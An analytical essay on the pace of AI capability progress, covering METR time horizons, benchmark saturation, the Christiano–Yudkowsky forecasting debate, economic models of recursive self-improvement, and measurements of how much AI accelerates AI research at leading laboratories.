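| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the result would capture the qualitative change many people had felt. On METR's measure, the time horizon rose from about two seconds to nine, just over two doublings. That looks like steady progress, and it hardly explains why people were so impressed.

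The recent values are very uncertain. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. A correction in March 2026 then lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The intervals are this wide because few of the tasks are long, so when a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has to guess where it would start to fail. In May 2026 METR said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

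### How fast does the horizon double?

METR has published several doubling times, which differ mainly in the period they cover. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months for models from 2019 to early 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* gave three figures, all for periods ending in late 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
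| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of rate greatly affects forecasts. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the slowest rate gives about 44 hours a year later (roughly a working week), while the fastest gives about 206 hours (five working weeks). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. This suggests that the 89-day figure relied too much on a short run of good results.

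The ECI gives a similar rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. The agreement would be more reassuring if the two measures were fully independent. Both rely on tasks that a computer can mark, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks, so progress on both measures could speed up without an equal improvement on other tasks.

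Opus 4.6 is the largest apparent step in the recent series. METR's estimate of its time horizon is more than double that of Opus 4.5, which was released 73 days earlier. Opus 4.6 was one or two months ahead of a trend that doubles every 89 days and five to seven months ahead of the slowest trend, depending on how much the March correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5. The uncertainty in either model's time horizon is larger than these leads.

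The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in this easy range. If Fithian is right, METR's chart makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, and so understates the later acceleration.

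### Longer and messier tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse on tasks that depended on judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

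Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is wide and growing. He compares the charts with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He finds that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's models could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes part of this to selection, because benchmark tasks must have a clear right answer.

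The tasks in real work are selected too, because staff probably give better models harder jobs, which would hold down the measured success rate. The record also covers only four months at one company, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less detail. Still, his comparison is a serious challenge to reading the time horizon as a measure of usefulness, though the alternative he describes is slower growth rather than a jump.

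### Single tests that went from nothing to nearly everything

Progress looks much less smooth on individual benchmarks. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, wrote in December 2024 that the best language models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. That month, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

The ECI formula shows how steady progress can produce a leap like this. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at GPT-4o's level of 128.8 should score about 3%, and one at the released o3's level of 147.1 should score about 59%. Years of progress barely change the score while models are far below the test's difficulty, and the score then rises quickly as they approach it.

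Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a later version made up of games, rose even faster. People could solve every game, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, all the leading AI systems scored below 1%. R&D World reports that the best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50%. The foundation then recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than six months after the launch. It used the same standard software to connect each model to the games.

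General progress explains only part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.6 and Astra are about 12 ECI points apart. If scores rose with ECI as steeply as they do on ARC-AGI, 12 points should lift a score of 0.5% only to about 6%. Either ARC-AGI-3 is more than twice as steep, or these models improved at something its games require much faster than they improved overall. The software that connects the model to the games also makes a large difference. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that, according to R&D World, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

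FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has a similar history. In July 2025 the best score was about 5%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Fable 5 reached 88%. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. These scores come from more than one version of the test, because Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys lower good models' scores.

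Scores on hard tests start near zero because researchers choose problems just beyond current models, since a new benchmark that models already pass would not be useful. Models then improve by about 14 ECI points a year, which is fast enough to raise scores on a test as steep as ARC-AGI from 20% to 80% in about eleven months. Steady progress therefore usually produces a sudden rise on a new, hard test, and only an unusually steep rise, such as the one on ARC-AGI-3, needs further explanation.

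### Why a combined score looks smooth

Combining tests of different difficulty removes most of these leaps. For example, five hypothetical tests could be as steep as ARC-AGI, with difficulties of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 160 in steps of five, its score on the middle test goes from 11% to 26%, 50%, 74% and 89%. Its average over all five goes from 30% to 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The average rises in a straight line because the score on one test starts to climb as the score on another levels off.

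The ECI is more sophisticated than an average, but it smooths out jumps on individual benchmarks in much the same way. An invention that greatly improved one skill might transform the results on only one or two of the 41 benchmarks. A smooth ECI trend, like a smooth loss curve, is therefore better evidence against sudden jumps in general ability than against sudden jumps in narrow skills.

An average can also hide declines on individual tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra 69% on an office-automation test, against 60% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations, Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points below Sol's, which means its work would be expected to lose to Sol's about 56% of the time. Astra took far fewer steps per task than rival models, which may be part of the reason.

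If the optimisation argument is right, qualities nobody is working on will change most abruptly. A release in November 2026 is a small test of this. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with 5.2, the score on a demanding coding benchmark rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, and the score on RoboDojo, which involves controlling a simulated two-armed robot, rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* says the improvement in robot control extended to tasks the model had never explicitly trained on. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates the new version to 9 November, only about ten weeks after the previous one.

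Many of Anthropic's customers pay for coding, while robot control looks more like a side effect, so the pattern fits the idea that economic optimisation makes progress continuous. But the evidence is one pair of tests from one release. RoboDojo may be a steeper test, and Anthropic may have worked on robotics more than the report suggests.

Cyber skills are a more worrying case, because AI's ability to attack computers could grow quickly even if average capability grows steadily. AISI found that two models from 2026 exceeded the trend it had fitted to earlier models on its cyber tasks. The trend may have steepened, these models may be unusually good at this kind of work, or the line may have been a poor fit to begin with. The latest step looks smaller. Mediasat reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more software vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 on one of Anthropic's internal tests, but was roughly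 level with the company's cheaper Opus 5.5 on the others.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree on terms for most of their proposed bets, but they recorded forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had given more than 16%. Christiano also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those contests.

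In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the usual time limits. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was also the hardest for the students.

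Yudkowsky had given the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano did. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted them equally should have moved to favouring Yudkowsky by about two to one. That is a modest win, because he also thought a gold medal unlikely, unless by "more than 16%" he meant much more.

The forecast was also about how soon AI would win gold, so it could come true without a jump. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, although they took up to three days on some problems. Anyone who saw that result had a year's warning. Christiano underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, as he did the value of AI coding tools, but the last step to gold was the kind he expected.

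The overall record fits his view better. No new model since 2020 has come close to being ten years ahead of trend on either broad measure. Even the reasoning models, the clearest break, were at most about four years ahead of the trend from an unusually slow period. The acceleration of 2024 supports him less clearly. It is compatible with smooth progress, but a forecaster who extended the 2023 trend would have been badly wrong by 2025.

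Yudkowsky can point to ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, where models went from failing almost completely to near-perfect scores within about a year. Test results may therefore give very little warning before AI becomes able to do something. The smooth overall record is also only weak evidence against his view, because he never ruled out years of steady progress before AI crossed a critical threshold. If, to use invented numbers, Christiano's view implied an 80% chance of no broad jump between 2021 and 2026, and Yudkowsky's implied 60%, the absence of a jump would favour Christiano by only four to three. That is less than Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad.

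## Could AI that improves AI turn steady progress into an explosion?

Progress since 2020 has been fairly smooth, but for most of that time people did nearly all the research behind it. If AI systems took over that research, each better system would speed up work on the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and in 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether it would break the trend or only steepen it.

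### Mediocre before great

Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that even simple continuous models of self-improvement do not change so gradually. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. A tiny increase in this factor, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing.

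Suppose each reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 100 generations, the growing reaction has 1,105 and the other has 905. After 10,000 generations, the growing reaction has about 22 million and the other probably has none. How suddenly anyone notices the threshold therefore depends on how long a generation lasts. With a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. That takes less than a tenth of a second if each generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, and 58 years if each lasts a month.

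Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. He sees no reason for this to happen only when AI can double its own ability in ten seconds. If people take about a year to make AI twice as useful, he expects AI to start at roughly that pace too. He imagines AI doubling the whole field's speed, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three.

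If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, research is eight times as fast after 21 months and 32 times as fast after just over 23. Its speed would become infinite after two years. Real research would hit some limit before then, but Christiano was happy to call his own view "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth". He and Yudkowsky both expected very fast progress eventually, but disagreed about whether people would first see a year or two of obvious acceleration.

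The crossover can look abrupt even without feedback. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says human research effort is growing by less than 5% a year and AI's contribution is growing far faster. In this invented example, human research grows by 5% and AI research quadruples each year.

| Year | Human research | AI research | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
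| 1 | 105 | 4 | 109 | 8% |
| 2 | 110 | 16 | 126 | 16% |
| 3 | 116 | 64 | 180 | 42% |
| 4 | 122 | 256 | 378 | 110% |

Each kind of research grows at its own constant rate throughout, yet growth in the total rises from 8% a year to 110%. Someone watching only the total would think something had changed in the fourth year.

Yudkowsky thought the crossover was too vague to predict anything. He asked whether it would count if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the field's overall output, with whatever bottlenecks it has in practice, and that he would be wrong if AI never doubled that output. Economists have tried to make the idea of a crossover more precise.

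### The standard growth model

Most models of recursive self-improvement borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. If *A* is the level of AI software and *R* is research input, then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress. It is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

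When people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so *R* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are above 1.

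The returns, *r*, can also be read as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research raises efficiency by more than enough to support the next doubling. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
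|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | 30 years |

If *r* is 1.5, the doublings come so quickly that the equation reaches infinity after about 41 months, whereas if it is 0.7, software keeps improving but more and more slowly.

Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it makes λ 1.5 in the first row, which is too high if researchers duplicate any work. If λ is 1 and β is two thirds, *r* is still 1.5, but the doublings take 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months and the model reaches infinity after 58 months. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on the individual values of λ and β.

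The model has the threshold that Yudkowsky described, but crossing it may make little difference for years. With β at 1, ten doublings take 116 months if *r* is 1.01 and 124 months if it is 0.99, so anyone living through them would have trouble telling which side of the threshold they were on. At 1.01 the equation reaches infinity, but only after 145 years. For AI progress to explode quickly, *r* has to be well above 1 or the first doubling has to be very short.

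### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools several estimates and finds that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The number of staff at leading laboratories multiplies by about 2.4 each year. Dividing the logarithms of these factors, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an *r* of 1.07. At that value, each doubling of research input makes AI software about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of two needed to keep the process going.

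The research organisation Forethought has published two well-known estimates. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then built a fuller model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Tadepalli compares his figure with both estimates and with those of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

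| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The results also depend heavily on how one measures efficiency. Of the sources Tadepalli pools, taken alone, the falling price of answering a set of difficult science questions would give an *r* of about 1.4, while the part of past algorithmic progress that did not depend on larger training runs would give only about 0.1. The low figure is particularly relevant if chips are scarce, because a laboratory with a fixed stock of hardware could not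 keep gaining from methods that work better at larger scale.

Tadepalli's data also cover different periods. His staff figures go back to late 2022, while his data on the price of answers run from April 2024 to November 2025. A year of unusually good algorithms or unusually fast hiring could move his estimate across the threshold.

Laboratories have also been adding compute for experiments. If some of the past progress came from that compute, dividing all the progress by the growth in staff overstates the researchers' contribution. For illustration, suppose that staff and experiments matter equally and that compute for experiments has quadrupled every year. Tadepalli's figures then imply that doubling the number of researchers without adding compute would produce only about 0.4 doublings of efficiency, instead of 1.07. Davidson and Houlden adjust their estimate for the added compute, but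 also for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as cheaper to run.

The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether *r* is above or below 1.

### Waiting for experiments

One of Davidson's calculations, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, shows why many people expect AIs that do research to make a large difference. He supposes that 20,000 good software researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 person-years of work. By the time AGI arrives, people will have found the easier improvements, so he assumes a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million person-years.

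Davidson estimates that if the developer used a tenth of its training compute to run AGIs, 100 million of them could work on software. Dividing 4 million by 100 million gives about two weeks for the first doubling, which he rounds up to about a month.

This treats 100 million AIs as 100 million times as productive as one. But AI researchers learn much of what they know by training models to see what works, and those experiments need chips. A hundred million researchers with the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

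How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists describe with a parameter called ρ. When ρ is zero, more thinking always helps, though by less and less, but when ρ is below zero, extra thinking can achieve only a limited amount. Davidson and Houlden in effect set ρ to zero, while Davidson used −0.5 for such bottlenecks in an earlier model. In the table, thinking and experiments start out equally important, and compute for experiments stays the same.

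| AI researchers multiplied by | Research output if ρ = 0 | Research output if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 4.0 times |

With ρ at −0.5, no number of AI researchers could raise output more than fourfold in this example. The loop would stop accelerating soon after AI took over, even if it looked explosive at first. According to Tadepalli, published estimates of how easily research labour can replace research compute range from not at all to fairly easily, so the choice of estimate could change the whole forecast.

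Developers might partly get around the shortage. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and a clever researcher may need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds could keep the loop going. They would help least with ideas that only work in very large models, because testing those takes a lot of compute.

### Tasks that stay human

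In practice, AI will do some research tasks before others, and people will have to do the rest. The discussion so far has assumed that AI does all the research or none of it. In the simplest case, research needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and the people who did that work move to the remaining 10%, research can be at most ten times as fast.

Tadepalli allows some tasks to make up for others, which raises this limit a lot. With the degree of flexibility he thinks most likely, automating 90% of the work could multiply research output by up to about 370. Reaching that maximum would require an unlimited supply of AI labour, but it shows that a loop can become very fast while people still do part of the work.

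Tadepalli also thinks the standard model wrongly treats all kinds of researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work each chip can do on those tasks.

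An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost immediately, but progress is still limited by how fast people finish theirs. The laboratory has a different problem if only capability improves, because it has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks and never gets a larger AI workforce.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizons measured by METR. He assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none above it. Using the time people take on METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Three doublings would leave people with less than 7% of the work they do now. About 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from better software, so he counts only that part when he holds compute fixed.

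His best estimates are 3.45 for the returns to capability, far above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for the returns to efficiency. In his model, a fall of about 6% in the returns to efficiency would prevent an explosion. When he varies all the inputs at random, an explosion occurs in 49% of cases, and efficiency is more limiting than capability in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a real explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

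Capability may be further behind than he thinks. AI research also involves judging which questions are worth asking, and METR found models much weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. Still, if the estimate of 3.45 is three times too high, the true value would be just above the threshold.

The larger gap in Tadepalli's model is that it leaves out compute for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it would be. The model also counts an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as just a more efficient worker, which may make an explosion look harder than it would be.

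### How long does each round take?

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips and no tasks left for humans has to wait for its next model to train. If training takes four months, the laboratory can complete only three rounds a year. It could use a tenfold gain in software efficiency to cut a 100-day training run to ten days, but the resulting model would be no better than before. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which developers use part of their gains to train faster, and found that their broad conclusion still held.

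In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that most models neglect the time needed to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if AI could benefit from a tiny gain immediately. But AI improves in steps, and a better model has to be finished before it can help design its successor.

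If every round of improvement takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite improvement, however large they are. Reaching infinity in a finite time requires infinitely many rounds, so the rounds have to keep getting shorter.

Ord's example comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. This works only if the systems can shorten every part of the process, including building and installing the chips.

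Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. Changing the software tools around a model might take seconds, but he expects such changes to eventually stop helping if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips could take decades.

He therefore expects progress to speed up while AI is shortening the loop, then settle into rapid exponential growth once the loop can't get much shorter. Eventually it would level off near some limit. That limit might be the best possible intelligence, but it could be much lower, because silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data have limits of their own.

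This is a reason to worry less about infinite growth, but growth could still be very fast. If Christiano's doubling time shrank from a year to a month and then stayed there, AI research would still become about 4,000 times as fast over each following year. Ord himself points out that making human research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

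Ord also doubts that measurements can settle whether an explosion has begun. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is accelerating, but growth that continued in this pattern would never reach infinity in a finite time. Whether growth does so depends on what happens much later, which nobody can see in the early data. Returns above 1 are therefore some evidence for an explosion, but they don't prove that one will happen. Ord recommends that leading laboratories report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly the loop could run.

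### What the takeoff models predict

The best-known model of the whole takeoff is Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He predicts that AI would go from doing 20% of jobs to doing all of them in about three years. He starts from a guess that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) as one able to do 20% of them. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

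If AI doesn't help, crossing this gap takes eight years in a simple version of the model and about twelve in a more detailed one. Letting AI do more and more of the work on software, chips and the wider economy cuts the twelve years to about five. When Davidson allows for uncertainty in the inputs, the median is about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other jobs. In the middle 80% of his simulations, the crossing takes between about ten months and twelve and a half years.

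He expects superintelligence to follow within another year because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

Astral Codex Ten changed the model's inputs and found the explosion hard to remove. It disappeared when extra researchers working in parallel were almost useless, or when bottlenecks dominated everything. Astral Codex Ten considers both assumptions hard to reconcile with ordinary economic evidence, though it grants that having 100 million AI workers would be very unusual. The model's conservative preset also removed the explosion, even with those two settings returned to normal, so the result does not depend on a single input.

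Davidson assumes continuous progress, so his model can't test whether finding a missing insight could make capability jump. It shows how fast a takeoff could be without such a jump.

Davidson and Houlden start later, when AI can already do all AI research. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect bottlenecks to keep software progress to about 8 times its previous speed at first, with a range of 2 to 32. They assume that chips stay fixed and that software can improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before it reaches its limit.

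They also assume that *r* falls steadily as software approaches the limit. If *r* starts at their median of 1.2 and software can improve ten-billion-fold, or about 33 doublings, *r* drops below 1 after only five or six doublings. Progress then begins to slow from its very high speed. In this case, the acceleration is brief and much of the gain comes from the initial speed-up.

They measure progress against the recent pace of software and compute combined. Since they attribute about half of recent progress to each, software alone has to improve twice as fast as it has recently to match that pace.

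| Amount of recent progress | Chance of achieving it within a year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

About three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and about three more between ChatGPT and o3. A similar gain in one year, starting from AI that can already replace human researchers, would be very hard to adapt to. But Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would need a completely new approach to AI. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

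AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress. If ten years of progress took four months, someone who tested AI twice a year might record a jump, even though the model contains only small steps.

| Model | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | AI gradually takes over tasks, while spending and chips keep growing | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about 3 years |
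| Davidson and Houlden | AI already does all AI research, with fixed chips | Probably over 3 years of progress in one year |
| Tadepalli | People always keep some tasks, with fixed chips and staff | Explosion in 49% of simulations |
| Ord | Every round of improvement takes time | No infinity unless rounds shrink towards zero |

These results are more compatible than they look. Davidson's first model covers the period before full automation, and his model with Houlden covers the period after it. Tadepalli asks whether acceleration can sustain itself indefinitely, so he would not count it as an explosion if progress became eight times as fast and then gradually slowed, even though that could produce several years of progress in one year.

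The main disagreement is about bottlenecks. Davidson and Houlden assume that more AI researchers are always useful, even with fixed compute for experiments. If ρ is well below zero, much of their acceleration disappears. Tadepalli's model can't resolve this because it doesn't include experiments, and Ord's point about generation time doesn't cover how much each round would achieve.

Some of these forecasts assume a fixed number of chips, which makes them too cautious, since companies would probably keep buying more. Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI is doing, check that it is safe or deal with legal risks. In practice, such checks could easily become the slowest part of the loop.

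### Does optimisation smooth the loop or strengthen it?

Heavy investment seems to make the loop start more smoothly and to strengthen it. Companies have good reason to use AI in their own research as soon as it saves their staff any time, so they get a small speed-up from weak systems before a large one from better systems, much as Christiano expects.

But the same companies also profit from improving the qualities that drive the loop. Software that needs fewer chips to produce an answer makes each customer cheaper to serve, and it lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Tadepalli finds that this kind of efficiency is the most likely bottleneck, so companies are already under commercial pressure to improve it. When he ranks his simulations by how fast efficiency improves, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

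More spending doesn't necessarily raise *r*, because faster efficiency progress doesn't count as higher returns if research input has grown just as quickly. Years of heavy investment also use up the easier improvements before AI takes over. Davidson assumes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work by then, which greatly slows the progress he calculates. The optimisation argument is therefore a reason to expect few sudden jumps, but it doesn't imply that the rate of progress will stay the same.

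Christiano did, however, think a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. In the example where AI research quadruples every year, researchers who ignored AI until the fourth year would go from 122 units of research to 378 as soon as they became willing to use it, while researchers who had used it all along would reach the same level without the jump.

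## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Companies can benefit from using AI in their own research long before it can do all of that research, and by late 2026 the leading ones were using it heavily. Three figures published between September and November measure different things, so they could all be right even though they seem to conflict. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

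### Why the figures differ so much

People often confuse the share of the work that AI does, the speed-up on single tasks and the speed-up of progress as a whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The first 80 days shrink to eight, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Outsiders couldn't calculate that overall speed-up if they knew only that AI does 80% of the work, or only that it makes that work ten times faster. The 80% also depends on measuring work by how long it used to take, since AI's part now takes eight of the 28 days, or 29%.

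The table shows how fast the whole project goes under other assumptions.

| Speed-up on AI's part | AI's part is 26% | AI's part is 80% | AI's part is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 1.3 times | 4.8 times | 16.8 times |
| Unlimited | 1.4 times | 5 times | 20 times |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

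Faster research also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount. Part of that progress comes from using more compute, and faster researchers do little to increase the supply of chips. If half of a laboratory's progress came from growing compute and half from better software, making software progress 3.6 times as fast would make total progress only 2.3 times as fast.

### How much of the work does AI do?

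Anthropic's 26% comes from the R&D Automation Index it published in September. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

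Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. Anthropic had its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so the models could have overrated their own contribution.

The categories may exaggerate how suddenly the share of AI-led tasks rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. A task counts as AI-led only once Claude can do most of it, so a modest improvement could move many tasks into that category at once, much as strict marking makes abilities seem to appear suddenly. The share can also rise without AI replacing anybody. If people keep doing the same 100 tasks and Claude leads 35 extra ones that nobody would have done before, Claude leads 26% of the total.

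Work that AI doesn't lead may matter just as much for speed. To use invented numbers, suppose AI-led work goes ten times as fast, the 64% of work where AI collaborates goes one and a half times as fast, and the other 10% doesn't change. Research as a whole would then go 1.8 times as fast, compared with only 1.3 times without the gains from collaboration.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was running AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, for 3.1 workdays per human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. By then, the typical researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

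eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher who sets four agents on the same bug and keeps the best fix uses four times as much agent time for one result.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type, using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what they wrote. This fits OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the measure probably understates planning, since deciding what to study takes far fewer words than writing the code to study it.

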